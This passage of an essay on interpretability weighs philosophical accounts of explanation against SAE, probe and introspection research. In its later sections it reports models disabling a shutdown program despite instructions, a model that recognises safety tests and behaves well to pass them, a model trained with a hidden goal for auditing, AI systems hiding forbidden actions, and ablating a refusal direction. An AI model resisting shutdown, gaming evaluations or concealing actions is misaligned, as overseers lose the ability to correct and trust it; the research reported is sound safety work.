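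Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, since the prompt contains no trace of the injection. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the hidden states alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often tell injections from ordinary trials, but they also reported injections in many of the added trials. When they could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no manipulation, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "no manipulation". These models may therefore be reacting to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used.

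Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model learns from examples to predict labels calculated from its hidden states. Simple probes given only the input embeddings predicted some of these labels at least as well as the model did. For other labels, Singh's team replaced a meaningful direction in the hidden states with an arbitrary one, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

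Models could still have some access to their hidden states, even though they failed with arbitrary directions. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, a model can report only the small part of its hidden state that lies in the J-space, and an arbitrary direction would lie mostly outside that space. Singh and colleagues claim only that the original experiments did not establish introspection, and their controls support that claim.

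The lens study included its own version of the injection test. The researchers injected the direction for a concept into the user's message, began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and let the model name the thought. When they injected the direction for "lightning", the model said "lightning", and it named the injected concept in most of the 100 cases they tried. Components outside the J-space had little effect, and almost none when the researchers stopped them from changing the J-space. This is strong evidence that the content of the model's report depends on its hidden state.

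But the model did not have to notice that anything had happened, because the researchers had written that part of the reply. They had also chosen a direction that, by definition, tends to make the model say "lightning". An attention head could copy that direction forward at the right moment without the model representing its own state. To find out whether a separate process monitors that state, researchers would have to trace how the model produces the report, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the sum.

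## The difference between explaining a model and understanding it

A faithful explanation of a model may not be enough to understand it. Suppose researchers trace every step by which a large language model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and draw the result as a circuit diagram with 300,000 neurons and 5 million arrows. Every label is correct, and a computer that runs the diagram predicts the effect of any intervention on the model. Someone who read one arrow per second for eight hours a day would need almost six months to finish, and might still not understand the model. Philosophers of science disagree about what else that person would need.

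### Having an explanation and grasping it

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends the "simple view" that a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Knowing that the explanation is correct is not enough. He imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but can't see how. This person knows every part of the explanation but doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold. Someone who has a model's circuit diagram and knows from tests that it is correct is in much the same position.

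The simple view depends on what "grasp" means. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. One of his examples is a biology student learning to model animal populations. Such models often assume that the animals mate at random. If they actually mate with their neighbours, the model underestimates inbreeding, so biologists replace the real population size with a smaller number, the "effective population". The student might memorise which formula to use in each case, and answer every standard question correctly, without seeing why the number has to change. Strevens thinks this student knows a correct explanation but only partly understands what it explains.

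A reader can know the labels in a circuit diagram without understanding what they describe. For example, the reader may know that a neuron is called "plural detector 48" and be able to look up its connections, but not know which new phrases would activate it. Someone who could recognise what all 300,000 neurons respond to would still have to grasp how the neurons fit together, because an explanation includes the relations between its parts. Strevens allows for degrees of understanding, so a person who follows the path through a single attention head understands the model a little.

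### Looser ties between explanation and understanding

Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. In one of his examples, someone who has played with a mechanical model of the solar system may understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, but be unable to put this into words. Lipton held that an explanation must be something a person can state, but Strevens replies that people can grasp explanations they can't state. An engineer who spent months changing values in a simulation of the circuit diagram might come to understand the language model in the same way. Lipton and Strevens could agree that she understands it and disagree only about whether she has an explanation.

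Lipton and Strevens disagree more seriously about a boxing match. Malloy, the better boxer, has agreed to lose to Wilson in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him down with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton says that a spectator who knows only about the agreement can understand why Wilson won. Strevens says that the spectator has the wrong explanation, because the punch decided the fight.

Backup components in language models raise the same question. Suppose attention head A carries the information that the subject is plural to the last token, and head B would do so if A failed. A researcher who knows only about B can explain why the model would have written "are" without A, but not how it wrote "are" in this run. Strevens's verdict seems right for a single run, but an explanation of why the model so reliably writes "are" should include B.

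*Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) holds that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how it behaves. The theory does not have to be true, but it must be intelligible, meaning it has qualities that help scientists build models with it. According to a review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, one test of intelligibility is whether scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. The circuit diagram fails this test, because its readers would have to run it on a computer even to learn whether an extra noun makes "is" more likely. But *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) holds that intelligibility depends on context and can change over time, so researchers with better training or tools might find the same diagram intelligible.

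Strevens thinks people can understand something without being able to construct the explanation themselves. For example, someone can understand the tides without being able to derive them from the law of gravity. He also distinguishes understanding why something happens from being able to explain things *with* a theory, which may be false. Historians of chemistry understand phlogiston theory, which held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, but the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion. Similarly, a researcher could become an expert on a network of transcoders, which substitute for a model's MLPs, without understanding why the model itself behaves as it does.

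In his 2003 account of explanation, James Woodward emphasises what would have happened if things had been different. For a language model, this could mean which verb it would have written if a certain attention head had copied a singular. Activation patching answers questions of this kind. The diagram contains an answer for every intervention, so by Woodward's standard it is an excellent explanation. But someone who looks up the answers one at a time may not get any better at working out the next one.

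Elgin (2004) argues in *True Enough* that scientists can gain understanding from models they know to be false. She calls such models "felicitous falsehoods" and says they help because they display features they share with the facts, much as a fabric sample displays the colour of a curtain. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* adds that many real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions. On this account, a diagram that shows 19 components and treats the rest of the language model as constant could help people understand the model better than the correct diagram with 300,000 neurons.

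All these philosophers could accept that the large diagram is a good explanation that nobody yet understands, but they would recommend different remedies. Strevens would want people to grasp more of the diagram, while de Regt and Elgin would also accept an account that is easier to use but less true.

### Learning about the world from an opaque model

People can also use a model to understand something else. A linguist might study Pythia-1b to find out why English speakers sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are". Even a complete account of how Pythia-1b produces verb forms would not show that people produce them in the same way.

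In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that people can use a model to understand the world even if they can't follow how the model works. She says the main obstacle to such understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. Repeating this step eventually produces a segregated board.

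The model shows that mild individual preferences *could* segregate a city. To show that they do, researchers needed evidence about real people's preferences. Studying the movements of individual coins more closely would not have helped, nor would running the model on a computer instead of a checkerboard.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | What it predicts | Evidence for the link |
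|---|---|---|
| Deep Patient | Future diagnoses of 78 conditions, from medical records | Partial: some patterns may reflect doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Melanoma classifier | Whether a mole is cancerous, from a photograph | Strong: doctors already know how melanoma affects a mole's appearance |
| Face classifier | Whether a person identifies as gay or straight, from dating photographs | Weak: the network also picks up grooming and photographic conventions |

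Given five pictures each of two men, the face classifier was right 91% of the time about which one identified as gay. Its creators saw this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and sexual orientation. Sullivan objects that grooming has nothing to do with prenatal hormones and that other research contradicts the theory. The melanoma classifier can help doctors understand why a mole needs a biopsy, although they can't follow its calculations. Since the two networks are equally opaque, she concludes that the difference comes from how strongly the evidence links each one to the phenomenon it models.

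Sullivan's critics accept that the link matters but deny that opacity is harmless. Comparing three opaque networks can't show how much more people would understand if one were transparent. The critics also reject her analogy with a program that computes factorials. A climate scientist can use such a program without knowing how it works, because she knows what a factorial is. Nobody has a similar definition of what a network that recognises handwritten digits should compute. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them.

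A network can also make accurate predictions for the wrong reasons. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a system that had learned from hospital records to predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had died less often, but only because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A doctor who relied on this pattern might send home the patients who most needed treatment. The critics argue that to rule out such errors, people have to know which features a network relies on, which requires understanding the network. They grant that an opaque network can predict well and help people form hypotheses, but think that understanding why something happens requires something close to its actual explanation.

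The asthma case partly supports both sides. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could have recognised the problem without studying the system's calculations, as Sullivan would expect. But they would first have had to discover that the system counted asthma as a good sign, so evidence about the world and knowledge of the model are hard to separate.

Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works, so her argument gives no reason to stop inspecting hidden states when that understanding is the goal. Her idea of link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it represents, also applies here because interpretability researchers build models of models. A transcoder network can be easy to read, but researchers still need evidence that it matches the original model.

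### A microprocessor with no secrets

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether standard methods from neuroscience could reveal how a microprocessor works. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand at every level, from single transistors to the instructions programmers use. They simulated it running three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and could record the activity of any transistor or disable it.

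"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a chip running three video games. Disabling transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, showed that some were essential for one game but not for the other two. These transistors carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, that one game may need and another may not, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, although representing brightness was not their function. The methods found real patterns but did not recover the chip's organisation.

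A part can look specific to one game, as in this invented example. One game starts by adding 3 and 1, and another by adding 2 and 1. In binary, the first sum (11 + 01 = 100) requires carrying a 1, but the second (10 + 01 = 11) doesn't. If we break the part that carries, the first game gets 2 instead of 4 and crashes, while the second still gets the right answer.

A different experiment could show what the part does. If the part carries a 1 out of the right-hand column, forcing it to do so in the second game should add 2 to the result, turning 3 into 5. We couldn't predict this from knowing only that the part is needed for the first game.

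As with the chip, researchers can inspect every part of a language model, but the chip study suggests that more measurements may not be enough to explain it. Probes can mislead researchers in the same way as the transistors whose activity varied with brightness, and ablation can mislead them in the same way as the "Donkey Kong transistors".

However, the chip's designers divided it into parts with separate jobs and recorded what those jobs were. Nobody did this for a language model, so researchers have no such record to check their results against. They can still run a stronger test than the ones Jonas and Kording applied to the chip, by proposing an algorithm and checking its predictions about what happens when internal values from one run are swapped into another. On the invented chip, such a test would favour "carries a 1" over "needed for the first game", but someone would first have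 to come up with carrying as a hypothesis.

### Is internal structure the right thing to explain?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that good explanations expose the structure a network has learned. They believe that a network that handles new inputs well already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, made up of its internal representations and the computations it performs on them. They call an ideal statement of this implicit explanation an "ur-explanation". They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's hidden states at each layer.

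Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this view with an argument that philosophers use to defend science. If scientific theories were far from the truth, their success at predicting new results would be a miracle, so successful theories are probably roughly true. Similarly, a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal structure did not roughly correspond to structure in the world. They apply the same reasoning to explanations of the network. If an explanation predicts the hidden states at every layer well, and interventions confirm its account of what those states represent, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

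A successful prediction is weaker evidence for an explanation of a network if many rival explanations make the same prediction, as happened in the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. Requiring an explanation to match every layer is a stricter test, but the result still depends on how researchers translate hidden states into the explanation's steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation also depends on its audience. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it roughly, and both need concepts they can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, because a good explanation is shorter than the observations it accounts for. Compression alone isn't enough, since zipping a document doesn't make it easier to understand. The diagram with 5 million arrows would be faithful but poorly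 compressed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider the possibility that models use "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. If such concepts were responsible for most of a model's behaviour, a faithful explanation of it might be impossible for humans to understand. They conjecture that people can understand whatever is important to a model's behaviour, given enough time and good tools, but they offer no argument for this.

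In 2019, Andrés Páez called for a "pragmatic turn" in explainable AI, starting from the people who need to understand a model. He argues that researchers have no clear goal until they say what it would mean for those people to understand it. He thinks the requirement that explanations be true is impossible to meet for many models, so he relaxes it and favours simpler models that approximate the original. By this standard, an enormous diagram of a model would be a poor explanation for almost everyone.

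Páez's view and that of Ayonrinde and Jaburi are compatible when a simple model leaves out details of the original but keeps its main steps. They conflict when the simple model gives similar answers by a different method. Such a model may help a bank customer learn how to qualify for a loan, but it doesn't show a researcher which part of the original to repair.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (June 2026) that internal structure is the wrong place to look for explainability. They draw on theories that treat thinking as something people do by acting in the world with tools and other people. On this view, a system is explainable if it gives people dependable ways to check what it is doing, coordinate with each other and correct mistakes.

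Their main example is a clinic that must decide whether a patient with chest pain needs a heart specialist the same day. The staff calculate

score = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause)

and refer the patient if the score is at least 2. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient gets the referral. Everyone can see what would reverse the decision. Later the clinic adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

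The clinic example is convincing about what staff need, but it doesn't show that internal structure is irrelevant, because controls are dependable only if they accurately reflect the system behind them. The score is useful because the parts staff can see determine the decision. If the screen showed this score while a neural network secretly made the decisions, staff could still change each entry and see the score change, but they might be wrong about which changes would affect a patient's treatment.

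Pafla and colleagues warn that researchers who look inside a model may find categories that they put there themselves. For example, people make attribution graphs readable by grouping features by hand and naming each group, and they may then mistake a group named "Texas" for one of the model's own concepts. But experiments can show that a category is wrong. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a direction that seemed to control agreement with the subject, until ordinary runs showed that it followed a different noun.

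Another of their examples shows why an accurate account of a system's reasons may not help its users. A clinic's screen keeps calling ticket numbers out of order, and the queue breaks down. The system displays its medical reasons, but people keep arguing. A clerk restores order by announcing that there has been a bus accident and the next two patients will be emergencies, after which the ticket order will resume. The waiting patients needed to know what would happen next. An engineer investigating why the system wrongly classed someone as an emergency would still need its reasons, and Pafla and colleagues accept that looking inside a model can help with analysis and debugging.

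### Simplifications that help and simplifications that only feel helpful

People can't follow 5 million arrows, so any explanation they can use must leave something out. Strevens suggests judging these omissions as claims about what makes no difference. For example, physicists use the ideal gas model to explain why halving a gas's volume roughly doubles its pressure. The model leaves out long-range forces between molecules, which is literally false, but Strevens interprets the omission as a claim that these forces make no difference to that result, which is true. Likewise, an economic model that assumes perfect rationality explains an event correctly only if people's irrationality made no difference to it.

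The same idea applies to language models. Suppose an invented model chooses between "is" and "are" using two numbers. The first, s, is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and c is the same for the noun closest to the verb. The score for "are" minus the score for "is" is

3s + 0.1c

A simple explanation is that the verb agrees with the subject. This leaves out c, the term for the closest noun. For "The keys to the cabinet", "are" scores 2.9 higher than "is", which gives it a probability of 0.948 if these are the only two options. For "The keys to the cabinets", the difference is 3.1 and the probability is 0.957. Because "are" scores higher in both cases, we can leave out c when explaining which verb scores higher, but not when explaining why the two probabilities differ.

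Now suppose that in very long sentences the subject's weight falls from 3 to 0.05. With a plural subject and a singular noun next to the verb, the difference is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the model writes "is". The explanation that helped with short sentences now predicts the wrong verb and doesn't show why.

We can judge the circuit that Yao and colleagues described in Pythia-1b in the same way. If leaving out a component means that it makes no difference, the circuit is wrong, because an omitted head also carries information about number. If it means only that the omitted components matter much less to the choice of verb in ordinary runs, their measurements support the circuit.

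Elgin argues that the falsehood itself can contribute to understanding. Other philosophers object that only the true parts of an idealisation do so and that the false parts are merely convenient. According to a review of Elgin's later book, also called *True Enough*, she holds that an inaccurate model provides understanding only if it has a suitable connection to reality. Strevens's approach is more practical for interpretability, because each omission becomes a claim that researchers can test by changing the part they left out.

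A false explanation can still feel enlightening. Strevens gives the example of creationists who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow this account and feel that they understand the canyon, but they don't, because the account is false. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, writes that both scientists and laypeople treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. Pafla and colleagues cite experiments in which persuasive explanations led people to abandon correct answers for wrong ones.

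A familiar explanation of a language model can easily create a feeling of understanding, even if it is wrong. The rule "the model makes the verb agree with the subject" matches what people learn at school and gives the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet". The rule "the model makes the verb agree with the first noun" gives the same verb. The two rules differ on a phrase such as "Near the cabinets, the key", where the first predicts "is" and the second predicts "are". A person who understands both rules can work out these predictions before seeing the model's answer, which may then show that the more familiar rule is wrong.

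## Testing whether explanations produce understanding

Researchers can measure understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do, with and without an explanation. They can also check whether an explanation predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, or helps someone fix a fault. These tests measure whether an explanation is useful, which isn't the same as whether it is true.

### Predicting a model's answers

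A model is simulatable if people can predict its output on new inputs. To find out whether explanations help, researchers show people some of the model's inputs and outputs and ask them to predict its answers to new inputs. The participants then study explanations and make another set of predictions:

gain = accuracy after the explanations − accuracy before them

Suppose a group correctly predicts 62% of a model's answers before seeing the explanations and 80% afterwards. Some of that 18-point gain may come from practice. If a second group sees the same examples without explanations and improves from 62% to 70%, practice accounts for about 8 points and the explanations for about 10.

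People can also predict a model's answers just by answering the questions themselves. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows every correct answer will predict it with 90% accuracy, even if they understand nothing about it. Researchers can prevent this by testing people on equal numbers of questions the model gets right and wrong, so that always predicting the correct answer scores 50%. The explanations should also be for inputs that aren't in the test, because an explanation of an answer can give that answer away.

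Hase and Bansal took these precautions in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Some participants predicted a classifier's output on new inputs. Others saw an input and the classifier's output, then predicted how the output would change when the researchers edited the input. The study tested five kinds of explanation for classifiers of film reviews and tabular personal data.

Only two of the explanation methods clearly helped participants. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around a single input with a weighted sum, helped only with tables. The other method, which compared an input with similar known examples, helped people predict the effect of edits. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help, so people's sense that they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

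Yanda Chen and colleagues applied a similar test to language models' own explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is correct. The explanations in the study often led to wrong predictions, and the more convincing ones didn't lead to more accurate predictions.

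Researchers increasingly use another language model as the predictor because it is cheaper than recruiting people. Karvonen and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, in which several tools for reading hidden states did no better than the transcript alone. Scores for automatic labels also come from this kind of test, although there the predictor estimates a feature's activity rather than the model's answer.

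A high score from a language model shows that an explanation contains useful information, but a person may still be unable to use it, as with the circuit diagram of 300,000 neurons.

### New kinds of input

An explanation can get a high score because most of the test cases are easy. In the invented model from the previous section, the verb agrees with the subject in ordinary sentences but with the closest noun in very long ones. Suppose a test has 90 ordinary sentences and 10 very long ones in which the two nouns differ in number. Someone who believes that the verb always agrees with the subject will score 90% overall but 0% on the long sentences. Researchers should report results for unfamiliar inputs separately.

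Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, recommends testing explanations with predictions that could easily fail. For example, researchers might look for a small change to a prompt that should stop a model from behaving deceptively, or write prompts to expose a weakness the explanation predicts.

They can also predict the effect of an intervention. If a chatbot's refusals depend on a single direction in its hidden states, removing that direction should make it comply with requests it would normally refuse. Members of the team had confirmed this prediction in earlier work. The result is good evidence that the chatbot uses the direction, but the direction might represent either the decision to refuse or the harmfulness of the request, since a model that can't detect harm would also comply. Researchers could test which it is by removing the direction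 and asking the model whether the request is harmful.

### Repairing a fault

If an explanation correctly identifies the cause of a problem, changing that cause should fix it. Google DeepMind researchers tried this when models appeared to resist shutdown. While solving a series of maths problems, a model received a message that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. The model could disable the shutdown program, and sometimes did even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

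In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

The repair supports their explanation, but a model that wanted to avoid shutdown might also obey a firmer instruction. A more decisive test would remove the conflict without making the instruction firmer, for example by announcing the shutdown only after the last problem. If the model was merely confused, it should then have no reason to interfere. Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted after the repair, so the explanation may not apply to them.

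A repair can succeed even when researchers understand little about the mechanism. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. To weaken this recognition, Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the hidden states, which raised the measured rate to about 8%.

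Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses this case to argue that interpretability researchers should judge their work by tasks connected to safety. But if the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the behaviour behind the 8% figure rather than revealing it. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt this happened but recommend checking for it.

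### Finding a hidden goal

Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether other people can find it. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to find it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a team that could only prompt the model and read its replies failed. People who already knew the goal later compared eight techniques, and the most effective were searching the training data and examining features from a sparse autoencoder.

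This is one of the better practical tests of understanding, because the researchers know the answer and the auditors have to find it themselves. But a team could succeed without learning much about the model's computation. The training data included documents that openly described the behaviour, so some of the successful methods were essentially sophisticated text searches. If a model developed a hidden goal by itself, there might be no such documents to find. In later audits, natural language autoencoders sometimes helped agents succeed without the training data.

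### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any hidden state into a readable list of features. They mostly measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt hidden states from a given number of active features. They later considered this a mistake, because they did not know how small the error had to be for the features to be useful, or what a smaller error would let them do.

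The team learned more from practical tasks. They expected a classifier built from a few readable features to be more robust than an ordinary probe, which can rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, such as their style or length. A classifier that used a feature for harmful requests should keep working when the style changes.

In March 2025, the team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested this idea on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on prompts unlike those in its training data. A classifier using only one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the classifier fitted the training data and worked on similar new prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

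The results for other tasks were mostly disappointing. Google DeepMind cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, but worse when all the text was in English. Autoencoders also performed poorly at removing knowledge from models.

Individual neurons have produced similar results as detectors of harmful text. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron may still be useful when researchers have no labelled examples, because they can choose it by its description.

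### What a practical failure shows

A classifier can fail even if every feature it uses has an accurate label. Suppose a model's hidden states each have four numbers. The first is 1 for every harmful request, and the other three mark requests about weapons, drugs and hacking. An autoencoder has learned one feature for each type of harmful request, but none for harm in general.

We train two detectors on requests about weapons and drugs, with harmless requests for comparison. The first uses the autoencoder's "weapons" and "drugs" features. The second is an ordinary probe with the smallest weights that give both kinds of harmful request a score of 1, about (0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0). Each detector flags requests that score above 0.5.

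| Request | Hidden state | Score from two features | Score from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Drugs | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Hacking | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Harmless | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Only the probe detects the request about hacking. The feature labels are still accurate, since the "weapons" feature is active on requests about weapons and the "drugs" feature on requests about drugs. But the probe's result shows that the list of features leaves out something the model represents, namely what all the harmful requests have in common.

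A failed test is stronger evidence against an explanation if that explanation predicted success. If one autoencoder feature were the model's complete record of harmful intent, that feature alone should be enough to detect it. In Google DeepMind's experiment, single features were not enough, which is good evidence that none of the features tested was a complete record. The experiment provides less evidence about whether the model uses any of the 20 features, because the ordinary probe had access to the whole hidden state and could use information that the autoencoder had lost.

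The probe's success doesn't explain the model either, because the model may not use what the probe detects. The probe is probably the better choice for detecting harmful requests, but finding out why the model answered one still requires interventions.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds can also suggest things researchers hadn't thought to look for, a use this comparison doesn't measure. To build a probe, researchers must already know what they are looking for. Google DeepMind's researchers credit autoencoders with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. They recommend autoencoders for this kind of discovery, but they recommend building a dataset to investigate a specific question.

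### Why two teams changed their aims

The Google DeepMind team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks partly because of its experience with autoencoders. In its December 2025 post, the team said it was "disappointed by the amount of progress" from such ambitious work, including its own. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the remaining error showed no sign of disappearing. Self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to use tools and write long chains of reasoning, so researchers had much more to explain than a single next-word prediction.

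The team also had positive reasons, since newer models behave in ways that researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognising safety tests. The post recommends trying simple methods first and choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that represents a more important future one. The researchers see the search for complete explanations as one of several approaches that might succeed, and say that it should also be judged by what it makes possible. They do not say that complete explanations are impossible or that everyone should stop looking for them.

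A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" but now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team will still study the basic science of how models think and generalise.

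Lindsey's stated reason is that "interpretability is needed for present-day safety work". Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it is doing. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

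The two teams reached similar priorities partly for different reasons. Google DeepMind emphasises slow progress towards complete explanations, while Lindsey mostly cites the growing need for partial ones. Neither team's change in priorities is strong evidence that models have no comprehensible algorithm, because a team could believe that a complete explanation exists and still decide that it would be found too late.

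### The risks of judging by results

A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind's researchers give the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that planned its lies more carefully. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways their tasks could fail. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the DeepMind researchers don't explain how to tell when a task has stopped tracking the real goal.

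*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more broadly that the projects that continue will be those that improve a metric, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Studying a model's hidden states takes a lot of resources, and under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with less demanding methods that use only the model's text.

This concern is serious for tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where a probe can outperform other methods without explaining anything. It is less convincing for tasks that require understanding, such as discovering a hidden goal or predicting the result of an intervention. Google DeepMind's post recommends tasks of both kinds.

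In a comment on the post, another researcher argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that this may be true and think some people should work that way, but they expect too many to choose such research because they enjoy it most. They suggest exploring freely for about two weeks, then checking whether the results can support a testable prediction. That seems a reasonable rule for a single experiment, but a new theory of how networks work could easily take longer.

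### The case for complete explanations

Four days after Google DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that the field was still making progress, because researchers were finding circuits that were simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model.

Cammarata, who argues that neurons are readable, is also optimistic. He calls his retrained version of InceptionV1 "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". He contrasts his recent results with two 2023 studies. In one, the typical neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, which he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

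Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that only about 2% to 4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B are still not understood. The studies used different models and standards, so the figures don't measure progress precisely, and Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Even so, if most neurons can be labelled reliably, one of the obstacles that discouraged researchers is smaller than they thought, though they would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

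Researchers also disagree about what a partial explanation can safely leave out. Those at Google DeepMind suspect that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the messy rules, or limit the harm these could do, while they study the clear structure.

Leaving rules out of an explanation is sensible if they make only small differences to ordinary answers. It is riskier if one of them causes dangerous behaviour in an untested situation. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and that testing behaviour alone may not detect a deliberately deceptive model. A complete explanation would include the rare rule, but people would still need a way to find it among millions of harmless ones.

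Some training methods are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and researchers often judge them by whether the model stops answering questions correctly. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped to show how. This finding supports looking inside a model even when its behaviour seems safe, though it did not require a complete explanation.

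In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a different kind of general understanding, a mathematical theory of how training shapes networks, including their hidden states and final weights. Like much of physics, it would predict broad averages instead of describing every part, since a complete description would be as large as the network itself. They compare this theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. The theory might predict how a change in training would affect most models, but an auditor would still have to examine a particular model to find out whether it had a hidden goal.
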